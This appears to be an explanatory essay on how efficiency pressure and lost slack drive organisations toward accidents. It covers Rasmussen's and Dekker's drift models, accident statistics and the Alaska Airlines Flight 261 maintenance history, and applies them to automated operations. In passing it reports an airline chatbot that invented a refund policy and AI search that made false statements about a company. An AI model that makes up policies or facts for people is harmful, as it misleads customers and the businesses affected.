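# Efficiency pressure, lost slack and drift toward accidents in automated operations

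## Slack, automated operations and the claim in question

Slack is the spare time, stock, capacity, staff or duplicate parts that an organisation doesn't need on a normal day but draws on when something goes wrong. Safety researchers have long argued that organisations tend to use it up. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, held that pressure to cut costs and workload pushes an organisation toward the point where it loses control of its process. Sidney Dekker, a safety scholar and pilot, described this drift as a series of small steps, each of which looked reasonable to the people who took it.

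Both wrote mostly about organisations in which managers decided how much to keep in reserve. Software now makes many of those decisions, and much of it optimises an objective that treats an idle machine or an unfilled hour only as a cost. The claim at issue is that such software removes slack until small disturbances turn into large accidents.

### Five forms of slack

In a hypothetical parcel depot, trucks bring parcels through the night, a belt with a scanner sorts them, and vans leave at six. After some bad nights, the manager has learned to keep a little of everything spare. Then the depot buys scheduling software and gives it one target, cost per parcel.

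| Form of slack | What the manager kept | What changed with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Sorting ended at five, an hour before the vans left | The depot takes later trucks, and sorting ends at ten to six |
| Stock | Two weeks of labels and a spare motor on the shelf | Labels arrive daily; the depot orders a motor when one breaks |
| Capacity | The belt could sort 1,200 parcels an hour and received 900 | The depot sells the gap to other shippers, and the belt receives 1,150 |
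| Staff | Two more sorters than the forecast called for | The roster matches the forecast |
| Redundancy | A second scanner, idle for fourteen months | The software lists the scanner as unused, and the depot sells it |

Each of these changes saves money every night, and the drawback appears only when something stops. A half-hour stoppage used to leave 450 parcels waiting, which the belt cleared in an hour and a half. Now it leaves 575, which take the belt eleven and a half hours to clear, longer than the night.

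The five forms of slack can also substitute for one another. The hour before departure is a buffer, meaning slack between two steps that keeps trouble in one from reaching the next. It could cover for a broken scanner as well as a late truck. The extra sorters could also cover for the scanner by reading labels by eye. So until the last slack is removed, anyone who reviews a single cut will correctly find that other slack remains to absorb the trouble.

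Researchers on construction projects, where delays are routine, have studied this overlap for some time. Formoso, Tommelein and colleagues (2021), in *Slack in Construction*, treat slack as wider than buffers and partly overlapping with redundancy. They argue that managers choose which combination of buffers to hold, since they can hardly do without any. Saurin, in *Removing Waste While Preserving Slack*, warns that the methods of lean production, a school of management focused on removing waste, deal with slack mainly as time and inventory, so a lean programme can reduce the other forms without anyone deciding to. Saurin and Werle (2017), in *A framework for the analysis of slack in socio-technical systems*, therefore assess different kinds of slack on a common scale, according to how well they cover each source of variability. The depot could use a similar assessment, because two weeks'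 supply of labels does not help on a night when three sorters are ill.

### Tight coupling

With the software, the depot is more tightly coupled than before, meaning that its parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly affects the rest. The sociologist Charles Perrow established this idea in safety research, building his theory of "normal accidents" on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes a tightly coupled system as one in which work cannot wait, the steps run in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and supplies, equipment and personnel have little slack. Any buffers have to be designed in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay, reorder and improvise, and can find substitutes that nobody planned. Perrow acknowledges that tight coupling may be necessary for the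 most economical operation and the highest throughput.

Perrow's "system accident" requires both tight coupling and interactive complexity, where small failures combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and operators could have handled any one of the four alone. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails, people understand what is happening but can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Removing slack tightens the coupling of an operation but does not by itself make it more complex. Perrow's theory therefore implies that the trimmed depot should suffer failures that spread fast but are easy to understand, more like a dam's than a reactor's. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique from MIT, accepts the difficulties Perrow describes but argues that he is needlessly pessimistic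 about managing them.

### Accident sizes and heavy tails

In many accident records most events are small and a few account for most of the harm. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The usual model is a power law, or Pareto distribution, in which the share of accidents larger than x, for sizes above some threshold u, is

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α

and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear power accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each in dollars. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the total. For accidents since 1980 they estimate α at about 0.55, so an accident ten times as costly is only about three and a half times rarer. If sizes followed an exponential distribution, accidents above ten times the mean would be some 8,000 times rarer than accidents above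 the mean. With α below 1, the model has no finite average. In practice, the average observed loss jumps whenever an accident sets a new record.

The same data show why accident frequency and size need separate treatment. Accidents per reactor became rarer after the 1970s, and among accidents costing over $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million after. Yet the tail of the loss distribution grew much heavier. Anyone tracking only the number of accidents or the typical loss would have seen steady improvement while the worst case grew. However, Wheatley and colleagues suspect that operators also began to report more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median without any change in safety. They also think it plausible that the industry raised its safety standards in the same period. If so, the tail grew heavier as protection increased,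 so lost slack is a poor explanation for it.

Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system*, measure the frequency and size of large outages separately, then combine them into one index. Using six years of records from a power utility in the northeastern United States, they count the events with at least ten line outages and multiply the yearly number by the average logarithm of event size relative to that threshold. Summer has 56 large events a year with an average of 0.74, and the other eight months have 37 with an average of 0.82. Summer is worse overall, 41 against 30, although its events are slightly smaller on average. They use logarithms because raw sizes vary so much that an index without them would need more than eleven years of data to be as precise as theirs is with about two. A firm that cuts its reserves and then has two quiet years has learned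 very little about how severe its worst outages could be.

Large events can be too few to analyse. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a paper on insuring against computer failures and attacks, notes that an earlier study found only six catastrophes in a decade, even though it set its threshold to include as many as possible. The paper instead assumes that small and large losses follow the same distribution, and estimates the large ones from the small. This is convenient, but it also assumes that nothing new happens among the largest losses.

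A precaution may affect only how often accidents happen or only how large they are, a distinction that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes from the literature on accidents. The depot's second scanner limited how many parcels missed the vans when the first one broke, but it did not make the first one less likely to break. Most slack works this way, so the claim about losing it is mainly about the size of accidents. The claim could be true even if accidents became rarer, so a falling incident count would not refute it.

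AI may be showing the same split, with incidents becoming rarer per use while the largest ones grow. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the period. Over roughly the same years, the largest cases went from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy to a solar company's lawsuit over false statements in Google's AI search. The company blames those statements for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. Trout and colleagues consider the incident data too noisy, and the period too short, for firm conclusions. Both cases are also legal disputes about what a system told people, which makes them an imperfect guide to breakdowns in a depot or a grid.

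### What automated operations covers

In automated operations, software largely sets the forecasts, schedules, staffing or control actions. At one end of the range, software makes the plan and people carry it out. HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, uses a tool of this kind called Timpani. The American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* says that Timpani forecasts staffing needs and builds nurses' schedules from expected demand, skills and preferences. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), relaying a Wired investigation, reports that about 130 of HCA's 190 locations have the tool. It also reports nurses' allegations that Timpani schedules too few nurses, or too few experienced ones, especially on Sundays. One nurse recalled shifts with four junior colleagues on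 which she delayed care for the sickest patients to guide them. HCA replies that nursing leaders make the final decisions. A handful of interviews cannot show whether these rosters are thinner than those head nurses used to draw up by hand.

Landi (2026) reports in *Vitalize secures $31M to scale AI-powered operating system for hospital staffing* that the startup Vitalize sells hospitals the same type of software, partly as a way to rely less on overtime and agency labour. Overtime and agency nurses are staff slack because a hospital calls on them when the roster falls short. Calling on them less often does no harm, and the slack disappears only if the agency contract lapses or the nurses who used to take extra shifts stop accepting them.

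At the other end are AI agents, systems that take broad instructions in plain language, plan, and then act with little or no human oversight. The telecoms company AT&T has nearly 500 agent-run workflows in production and means to triple that number in 2027, according to *AT&T uses agentic AI to reinvent business processes from the ground up* (Gillin, 2026). A central group maps each process and looks for steps and handoffs to remove. For instance, changes to fibre installation orders used to wait in a queue until an employee picked up the ticket and updated the record by hand. The queue caused delay, but it also served as a buffer in which a person handled each change. AT&T starts every workflow under human oversight and lets agents work alone once their accuracy reaches a percentage in the mid to high 90s and the risk is within a permitted level. The risk limit matters because an accuracy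 figure does not reflect how serious the errors are.

Human review is itself under pressure. In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, the technology journalist Mike Wheatley (2026) writes that most businesses have a person approve an agent's critical decisions, but that many users feel this defeats the purpose because the agents spend their time waiting. He describes an Amazon service that lets customers write limits for their agents and uses mathematical proof to verify that the agents will stay within them. Such software restores a safety margin, at least against dangers that someone thought to write down. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace human labour in power grids, transport and communications, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course.

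### The claim, link by link

The argument from efficient software to large accidents has four links, and it needs all of them.

1. Pressure rewards cutting slack. The saving arrives every night, while the loss arrives rarely and perhaps under a different manager. Perrow adds that more risky systems now sit in private hands, under competitive demands to run them harder. Evidence against this link would be firms in fierce markets that hold as much slack as sheltered ones, or firms that rebuild their reserves after a bad breakdown and then keep them. Perrow also sets a limit on how much the link can explain, since his purest system accidents happen with no production pressure at all.

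2. Software cuts slack faster or further than managers did. Without this the claim is an old one about management, with nothing in it particular to automation. The test is a comparison of similar sites before and after they adopt the software, across all five forms, because a warehouse may hold less stock and more vans. If total cover stayed level or rose, the link would fail.

3. The loss goes unseen. On an ordinary night a depot with one scanner delivers exactly what a depot with two delivers, and does it more cheaply. But the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose lessons Dobbe (2022) applies to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that systems migrate toward higher risk in predictable ways and that leading indicators can reveal the movement before an accident. If organisations routinely caught thinning margins like this and acted, the link would break. If they caught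 them and carried on, the danger would remain, but as a risk they had chosen.

4. A small disturbance then spreads. Once buffers fall below a critical size, delays accumulate instead of dying out. The awkward case is one that Perrow himself raises. When computers failed over the date change in the year 2000 the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, though a great deal of repair work and watchfulness had helped. Luck and location matter too. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, the US government counted 17 releases at home in twenty years with the same catastrophic potential, none of which met the other conditions for a catastrophe. What would count most heavily against this link is the same disturbance striking thin and well-stocked operations and doing similar damage in both. Such comparisons are scarce, for a reason Perrow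 gives: investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, and nobody visits the plants that had A and B and no accident. Redundancy complicates matters further, because the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that duplicate parts and safety devices can do more harm than good. Where he is right, a depot that sells its second scanner may be slightly safer for it.

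## Rasmussen's model of movement toward the accident boundary

A diagram in Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) did much to popularize the idea that everyday pressure reduces safety margins. Rasmussen had spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, where his group began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. The group often found that when it made one part of a system safer, people adapted in unpredicted ways that cancelled the gain. He concluded that cataloguing individual errors would not explain major accidents, and set out to describe the pressures that shape ordinary work.

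### Boundaries, gradients and random movement

Rasmussen's model represents the possible ways of running an operation as points in a region enclosed by three boundaries. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the organisation cannot cover its costs. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, staff cannot or will not do what the job requires. The third, which Rasmussen calls the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, is the accident boundary, where people lose control of the process and harm may follow.

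The organisation's current position in this region is its operating point, and two steady pressures, or gradients, act on it. Managers supply a cost gradient, which pushes it away from economic failure, and workers find their own effort gradient, which pushes it away from overload. If the accident boundary is drawn along the bottom of a page, with economic failure at the upper left and overload at the upper right, cost pressure pushes the operating point down and to the right, toward heavier workloads, while effort pushes it down and to the left, toward higher costs. The sideways pushes largely cancel and the downward pushes add up, so managers and workers can together move the operation toward an accident even when they disagree.

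The point moves irregularly. Written instructions never cover every local condition, and Rasmussen observes that people never follow them to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by obeying the rules. This leaves workers free to try small variations, and he likens the result to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. At the parcel depot, one sorter might stop taking a second look at smudged labels while another stacks heavy parcels nearer the belt. Many such habits come and go, but the ones that save effort or money are more likely to last, so the point drifts toward less effort and lower cost without anyone choosing that direction.

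A safety campaign pushes against the cost and effort gradients, but Rasmussen expects it to preserve the margin only while it continues, because the gradients persist. He has more hope for making the boundary visible to the people who work near it. He also doubts that a wider technical margin will last, since people adapt to better equipment, such as radar or anti-lock brakes, by working closer to the new limit. Safety then depends on how much room they have to recover once they reach that limit. If the new equipment makes loss of control more abrupt, the operation can become less safe than it was before.

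### Why layered defences decay

Designers of hazardous systems usually build in several defences, so that a serious accident requires all of them to fail. Rasmussen objects that this arrangement hides the deterioration of the defences, because when someone breaches one, the others still hold and nobody sees any effect.

The decay can be well hidden. A hypothetical plant has ten dangerous disturbances a year and three independent defences, each of which fails one time in a hundred when needed. All three fail together about once in 100,000 years. If the staff have quietly bypassed one defence, the remaining two fail together about once in 1,000 years. If they have bypassed two, the last one fails about once in ten years. Even then, most years pass without an accident, so a manager who joined two years ago has probably never seen one there.

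This arithmetic assumes that the defences fail independently, but a shared cost pressure weakens several at once. Rasmussen found this pattern in shipping when he mapped the conflicts behind a number of tanker and ferry accidents. The depressed market of the 1980s had weakened the checks on shore as well as those on board. Competition neutralised the insurers and national administrations that should have restrained shipowners, and the owners also influenced the classification societies, which certify ships.

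Rasmussen's most detailed example of how local choices combine is the Zeebrugge disaster. In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He draws the causes as a tree with branches in vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, traffic scheduling and vessel operation.

Several of these branches lead to impaired stability. The shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and passenger managers allowed too many passengers aboard. Elsewhere in the tree, operations managers transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the docking procedure had to change. The map also includes the berth designs at Calais and Zeebrugge, time pressure, standing orders, the captain's planning, the crew's working patterns, and what Rasmussen labels "unsafe heuristics", meaning risky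 rules of thumb.

How quickly the crew could safely work in port depended partly on how stable their ship still was, which people elsewhere, in a shipyard, haulage firms and a passenger office, had helped to determine. In turn, an overweight truck is less dangerous on a ferry whose crew dock and depart carefully. Each group could therefore change the limits of what was safe for the others without telling them. Rasmussen argues that nobody making such decisions day to day could see how they all interacted, although an investigator can easily trace this afterwards.

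Rasmussen writes that once the stage is set in this way, a quite normal variation in someone's behaviour can release the accident, and that if an extra precaution had blocked that trigger, another would very likely have come along later. The Zeebrugge map cannot establish this because it leaves out ferries with similar histories that stayed afloat, which is Perrow's objection to accident investigations. Some of its branches also have little to do with drift. For example, two ports can have different berths without anyone having cut corners. The overloading fits the theory better, since each extra load used up some of the ship's reserve of stability but did no visible harm until the last voyage.

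### The marginal boundary and how it moves

Because nobody knows exactly where the accident boundary lies, an organisation needs a more cautious limit to work by. In *Going solid*, a paper on patient safety in hospitals, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) call this limit the marginal boundary. It marks the riskiest way of working that the organisation still accepts. Deliberately crossing it breaks the organisation's norms. People who discover they have crossed it by mistake hurry back and often call the episode a near miss.

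The marginal boundary exists only by agreement, so it can move. Operations tend to settle close to it because costs and workload are lowest there, and pressure to reduce both also tempts people to step over it and see what happens. Cook and Rasmussen call this "flirting with the margin", and usually nothing goes wrong. The depot's rule might be that sorting ends by 5:15. On one heavy night it ends at 5:30, and every van still leaves full and on time. After a month of such nights, 5:30 is the rule, and finishing at 5:45 looks like a small exception.

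The marginal boundary creeps outward during long periods without accidents, while a painful and well-publicised accident tends to pull it back in a single step. Managers may take a clean safety record as proof that the boundary is sound, even though that record is one of the reasons it has moved.

Cook and Rasmussen also ask how far the operating point jumps, and they use this to separate three kinds of system:

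- **Stable low-risk systems** work far from the accident boundary and move in small steps.
- **Stable high-risk systems** also move in small steps but work close to the margin, so their safety depends on keeping the steps small. Here the authors place "high reliability" organisations, with American commercial aviation and nuclear power as examples of the type. Their staff share an accurate picture of where they are working, and the marginal boundary stays fairly fixed.
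- **Unstable systems** make sudden large jumps, which can carry them from low risk to high risk at once.

The chance that a jump crosses the accident boundary depends on the distance to the boundary relative to the typical jump size. As a rough illustration, suppose that the jumps follow a bell curve and that the boundary lies three standard deviations from the operating point. About one jump in 740 then crosses the boundary. Either halving the distance or doubling the typical jump size raises this to about one in 15.

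Holding less slack saves money and moves the operation nearer the accident boundary. It also tightens coupling, which makes the operation's jumps larger, as Cook and Rasmussen observed in hospitals where every unit was full. A stable high-risk operation can therefore become unstable without any change to its safety rules. Its managers may not notice, since they are used to working near the margin and have always done so without an accident.

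### From diagram to simulation

The diagram shows the direction of drift but not its speed or what might stop it. In *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) describe how Morrison and Wears turned the diagram into a computer simulation, and extend the simulation to shipping companies. Morrison and Wears reduced the diagram to one vertical axis, with greater safety at the top, and merged workload and cost into a single efficiency pressure. The other main variables are the operating point, a safety pressure, the marginal boundary, an efficiency boundary, and "excursions", which are temporary moves toward the accident boundary in search of better performance.

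Feedback loops connect these variables, and two of the loops hold the operating point steady. When the point sinks, safety pressure grows and pushes it back up. When it rises, efficiency pressure grows and pushes it back down.

Two further loops speed up the drift. When the operating point crosses the marginal boundary without an accident, the boundary moves down, so safety pressure weakens and the operating point sinks further. Morrison and Wears added that the efficiency boundary adapts too. Once an organisation has run at a lower cost for a while without an accident, it comes to expect that cost, and the pressure to economise increases. Rasmussen drew the economic boundary as fixed. If it follows the operating point downward, a company can be far from bankruptcy and still be under as much pressure as before.

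Nizar and colleagues separated workload from cost again, because on a ship they affect different people. Managers ashore save money by cutting crew. The remaining seafarers have more to do, so they rest less and take shortcuts, often without telling the office. In the simulation, efficiency pressure therefore raises workload, and higher workload makes the excursions larger.

They simulated two scenarios 100 times each. In one, the managers saw only some of the excursions on board. In the other, the managers saw all of them and set their safety and efficiency pressures accordingly. Over 15 simulated years, the company averaged 13.1 accidents with partial information and 7.8 with full information, a reduction of 41 per cent.

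With the partial view, the simulated company averaged 0.4 accidents in the first year and about 0.9 in each year after that, based on the differences between the 1-, 4-, 10- and 15-year totals. So the company uses up its initial margin within about a year, and accidents then occur at a steady rate. Full information lowered that rate to a little over one accident every two years. On these assumptions, managers who know about every shortcut still drift, but less far.

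None of these figures describes a real fleet. Nizar and colleagues chose the values on theoretical grounds, gave the variables no units, and tested the model only under extreme scenarios. The simulation shows that Rasmussen's account is consistent, because these loops are enough to produce drift and repeated accidents without any reckless decision, but it cannot show that real companies have these loops at similar strengths.

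### Limits of the model

Cook and Rasmussen present the model as a description of how organisations behave, not as advice on how close to the boundary they should work. They concede that only accidents show unambiguously where the boundary lies. An organisation that has had no accidents may be well inside the boundary or just short of it, and the diagram cannot show which.

Rasmussen also built into the model part of what it is supposed to explain, because he drew the pressures to reduce cost and effort as pushing operations toward accidents. They often do, but they can also reduce risk. A crew that avoids overwork is better rested, and a haulage firm that saves money by running fewer trucks has fewer trucks at risk of crashing. Whether a particular saving makes an accident more likely depends on whether it removes slack, which has to be judged case by case.

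The single accident boundary is also a simplification. The blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* (Surfing Complexity, 2021) contrasts Rasmussen's model with that of David Woods, another safety researcher, who describes an envelope with several edges, like the speed and altitude limits within which an aircraft can fly. Crossing any edge can cause an accident. An operation might therefore move away from one edge and toward another, which Rasmussen's diagram cannot show. Woods also argues that efficiency pressure makes a system brittle, so that it performs badly as it nears an edge.

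The missing units have prompted a recent attempt at repair. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that the diagram specifies no variables, no measure of movement and no measurable boundaries, and tries to supply all three for running software. When a request from one program to another fails, the software can send it again. A retry may rescue the request, but it also adds work. Krasnovsky tracks the share of all attempts that are retries, r, against a declared limit, ρ. The margin is m = ρ − r, and it changes by

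Δm = Δρ − Δr

A growing margin can thus mean that the software is retrying less, or only that someone has raised the limit. In marginal creep, the limit ρ rises along with the retry share r, so the margin looks healthy while the operating point moves outward. In two of Krasnovsky's test runs, the retry share was 16.67 per cent, under a limit of 50 per cent. It had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other, so the two would have looked equally safe from a single reading of each.

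Software is difficult to monitor because engineers keep splitting and replacing its components. A monitor that kept its original list of components could make only 129 of 362 assessments of whether the software was within its limit, and 48 of those 129 were wrong. A monitor that tracked the changes made 304 assessments, all of them correct.

In Rasmussen's model, though, the retry limit is a marginal boundary, a number that someone chose. Krasnovsky has not yet connected the limit to actual service failures, and leaves organisational pressures out of the measurement. The distance to the accident boundary is still unknown, even in a system that records every event.

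### When software makes the local choices

Surfing Complexity emphasises that Rasmussen intended his diagram as a model of people at work, whose preferences guided the choices that the rules left open. In an automated operation, the boundaries remain but the pressures change, because software makes many of those choices by following an objective that someone has given it.

Automation leaves cost pressure intact, because the owner pays for staff, stock and computing whether a person or software decides how much to use. The owner can now also write that pressure directly into the software's objective.

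A program does not tire, so it never skips a check because the check is tedious. When software takes over a task completely, the pressure to save effort disappears. That is one of the two pressures toward the accident boundary in Rasmussen's model, so drift should slow.

However, automation also removes the workload boundary, which was useful because overloaded staff complain, slow down or leave, and this limits how hard managers can drive an operation. Software offers no such resistance. In Krasnovsky's tests, 667 requests succeeded on a third attempt after two failures. A clerk might have given up or asked what was wrong, but the program kept trying until it succeeded or reached its retry limit. Retrying got these requests through but added to the load.

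Most automated operations still involve people, whose work still takes effort. A program that trims a crew to save money leaves the remaining seafarers in the position Nizar and colleagues describe, with more work and more reason to take shortcuts. Supervising software also takes effort. According to Surfing Complexity's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, engineers at the AI company Anthropic spend more and more time coordinating AI agents, which cannot judge when an interruption is worthwhile because they lack a good model of what the engineer is doing. Some engineers have responded by setting one agent to sort the requests of others, or to review another agent's output. This fits Rasmussen's effort gradient, since the supervisors are looking for an easier way to work. Whether it brings an accident closer depends on what the reviewing agent misses that an engineer would have caught.

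The random movement also changes when one program replaces many workers. A hundred workers who each vary their methods produce many small shifts, which partly cancel out. If one program makes the same choice at a hundred sites, there is less variation from day to day, but an update moves every site at once. Cook and Rasmussen gave a related warning about information technology in hospitals, which they regarded as a powerful form of coupling that could cause large movements of the operating point. They warned that it could also make it harder for staff to pull back from the margin when local conditions called for it, as they saw in some bar-code systems for giving medication. They also suspected that marginal creep would use up some of the safety that the technology added. They had no measurements to support these concerns, and applying them to AI agents is a further extrapolation.

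Safety campaigns have no effect on a program, but a limit written into its code constrains it and does not weaken over time. The people who can edit that limit are still subject to the cost gradient, and after a year without incidents, one of them may decide that it is too strict.

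## Dekker's drift into failure and how far it can be tested

Rasmussen's model explains which way everyday pressure pushes an organisation. Dekker wanted to know why competent people in closely regulated industries fail to notice the drift, and why the bodies meant to stop it often approve it.

In *Why we need new accident models* (2004), Dekker calls the process "drift into failure" and considers it the greatest remaining risk in aerospace, where accidents are already rare. His later book, *Drift into Failure* (2011), describes five features of it.

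### The five features of drift

Drift begins with scarcity and competition, which affect every organisation, including regulators. An airline has to stay safe and stay in business, but it gets much better information about how its business is doing than about how safe it is. Managers can measure an early arrival or a cheaper inspection at once, but they can't easily measure how much safety they gave up for it. If the aircraft lands, they tend to conclude that the decision was safe.

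Drift happens in small steps, much like the creep of Rasmussen's marginal boundary. This is why Dekker expects little from incident reporting. A missed inspection counts as an incident only until somebody lengthens the interval between inspections, after which the same gap is normal work. He concludes that accidents in very safe industries come from normal work that nobody would think to report.

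Dekker uses an idea from complexity theory, that small choices at the start can matter decades later. For example, the DC-8 airliner had two screws to tilt part of its tail, but the later DC-9 had only one, so maintaining that screw mattered much more.

Technology also behaves unexpectedly once it is in service. By early 1967, less than two years after the DC-9 began flying, its manufacturer, Douglas, knew of six screw assemblies that had worn about six or seven times as fast as predicted. Engineers and airlines then had to work out maintenance rules from incomplete data as they went along.

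Lastly, the regulators, manufacturers and industry committees that are meant to protect against accidents also take part in drift. They negotiate the rules with the firms that follow them, and they too rely on past success. Rasmussen had noticed something similar in shipping, but Dekker makes it central. He borrows from Leveson the idea that each level of an industry controls the one below by setting constraints on it. Drift is the gradual loosening of those constraints, and control fails when people at the upper level misunderstand what they control or get poor feedback.

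Two older theories overlap with Dekker's. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), described how NASA came to accept damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets because flight after flight returned safely. She called this change in what a group accepts the normalisation of deviance. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. His "practical drift" is the growing gap between written procedure and what each unit does locally, which becomes dangerous when units suddenly have to work together and each assumes that the others follow the written procedure. Dekker's theory also covers cases in which the written rule itself changes, so that people can obey it exactly and still drift.

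### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Dekker's main example is a change to a maintenance rule. On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83, a descendant of the DC-9, dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The MD-83's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that keeps the nose level, is tilted by a single steel jackscrew turning inside a nut of softer aluminium bronze. If the threads gave way completely, nothing else would hold the stabiliser. Designers expected the nut to wear by about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours if mechanics kept it greased. Mechanics checked the wear by loading the stabiliser and measuring the play between screw and nut, and the aircraft could keep flying with up to 0.040 inch of play.

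*Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), attributes the crash to worn-out threads and the wear to insufficient greasing. The NTSB also blames the longer intervals that Alaska had adopted for greasing and wear checks, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for approving them.

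| Date | Task | Interval | Approval and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Greasing | 700 flight hours | FAA approved the initial maintenance programme |
| March 1987 | Greasing | 500 hours, a reduction | No reason given in the accident report |
| July 1988 | Greasing | 1,000 hours | FAA approved; investigators could not establish what evidence Alaska offered, if any |
| February 1991 | Greasing | 1,200 hours | As in 1988 |
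| December 1994 | Greasing | 1,600 hours | As in 1988 |
| July 1996 | Greasing | 8 months, about 2,550 hours | FAA's inspector for Alaska accepted it, on the manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours |
| March 1985 | Wear check | 5,000 hours | FAA approved the initial maintenance programme |
| By July 1988 | Wear check | 26 months, about 6,400 hours | Needed FAA approval; investigators found no record of the evidence |
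| April 1996 | Wear check | 30 months, about 9,550 hours | FAA approved in advance, on the maintenance histories of five aircraft |

Dekker's version of these figures is smoother. He starts the greasing intervals at 300 hours and says the 1987 change lengthened the interval to 1,000 hours, but Alaska began greasing more often that year. The 300-hour figure comes from a 1964 Douglas certification document, whereas Douglas's first maintenance plan for airlines specified 600 to 900 hours. By 1996 the interval had grown more than eightfold from 300 hours, but only 3.6-fold from Alaska's own starting point of 700. Dekker also starts the wear-check intervals at 2,500 hours, which was the interval between heavy inspections known as C checks, but Alaska measured wear only at every second C check. The NTSB also makes an error, describing the rise from 5,000 to 9,550 hours as almost 200 per cent when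 it is 91 per cent.

Even with the figures corrected, the approvals fit Dekker's theory well. The manufacturer's 3,600-hour recommendation, which Alaska cited in 1996, came from an industry process that moved greasing into the package of tasks done at each C check. Nobody in that process analysed the tasks individually or considered the earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours, and the design engineers did not know about the change. Alaska's interval of 2,550 hours therefore looked cautious compared with an official limit that had little analysis to support it.

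The interval between wear checks lengthened in much the same way. Alaska sent the FAA the histories of five aircraft to justify less frequent C checks, and the wear check became less frequent with them. The histories could not have revealed a trend in wear, because mechanics did not have to record readings within the permitted range.

Part of the lengthening happened without anyone deciding on it. Wear depends on hours flown, but Alaska had set its intervals in months, and its aircraft were flying more each month, about 246 hours in 1988 and 318 in 1996. Between those years the wear-check interval grew by 15 per cent in months but by about half in flight hours. Even if Alaska had kept the 26-month interval, it would have amounted to some 8,300 flight hours by 1996, well past the manufacturer's limit of 7,000 or 7,200. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the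 head of the FAA, no other American airline at the time set these intervals in months without also capping the flight hours.

### How the two extensions combined

Frequent greasing and frequent checks are both forms of slack, because each leaves time to recover from a mistake. Most of the other aircraft in Alaska's fleet did not wear excessively on the eight-month greasing schedule, so the NTSB concluded that a proper greasing stays effective for about 2,550 hours. That figure gives a rough idea of how much time there is to recover.

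Suppose grease lasts exactly that long. With greasing due every 500 hours, as in 1987, mechanics could miss four greasings in a row and still do the next one in time. At 1,000 or 1,200 hours they could miss one. From December 1994, when the interval reached 1,600 hours, they could not miss any.

The wear check was supposed to catch a nut that was running without grease. In laboratory tests, unlubricated metal wore roughly ten times as fast as greased metal, which would mean about 0.01 inch of wear per 1,000 hours. The threads begin to give way at about 0.093 inch of wear. At that rate, a nut that just passed its check at 0.040 inch could run without grease for about 5,300 hours before it failed. A check every 5,000 hours would come just in time, but a check every 6,400 or 9,550 hours could come too late. The calculation is crude because it applies a ratio from small test specimens to a whole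 jackscrew.

In 1987, frequent greasing made a long gap between wear checks less dangerous. By late 1996, a single missed greasing could leave the nut dry, and the nut might fail before the next wear check. Alaska made the last two extensions three months apart, and the evidence it offered for each did not cover the other.

Alaska also had little slack when it last checked the aircraft's jackscrew for wear, in September 1997. A mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inch, exactly the limit, and planned to replace the part. Alaska had no spare jackscrew in stock, and staff wrote in the shift notes that the scheduled departure looked doubtful. Three days later a lead mechanic crossed out the plan, because the reading was within the limit, and ordered a recheck. The recheck gave 0.033 inch five times, and the aircraft went back into service. Alaska's only tool for this test did not meet the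 manufacturer's specification, though the NTSB could not determine whether it had distorted the reading. The aircraft then flew nearly 9,000 hours without another wear check before it crashed. Under the manufacturer's limit on the time between checks, mechanics would have had to measure the wear again at least 1,800 hours before the crash.

Board member John Goglia interpreted the same facts differently, and the other three members concurred with his statement. He called the crash a "maintenance accident". In his view, the jackscrew was robust and barely wore when properly cared for, and the crash could happen only if a series of people neglected their jobs. This is hard to reconcile with Dekker's picture of normal people doing normal work. Some of the evidence favours Goglia. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing thought the task took about an hour, whereas Boeing, which by then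 owned the design, estimated about four and a half person-hours. Alaska had also switched to a new grease without the internal signatures its own procedures required, although the new grease turned out not to have caused the wear.

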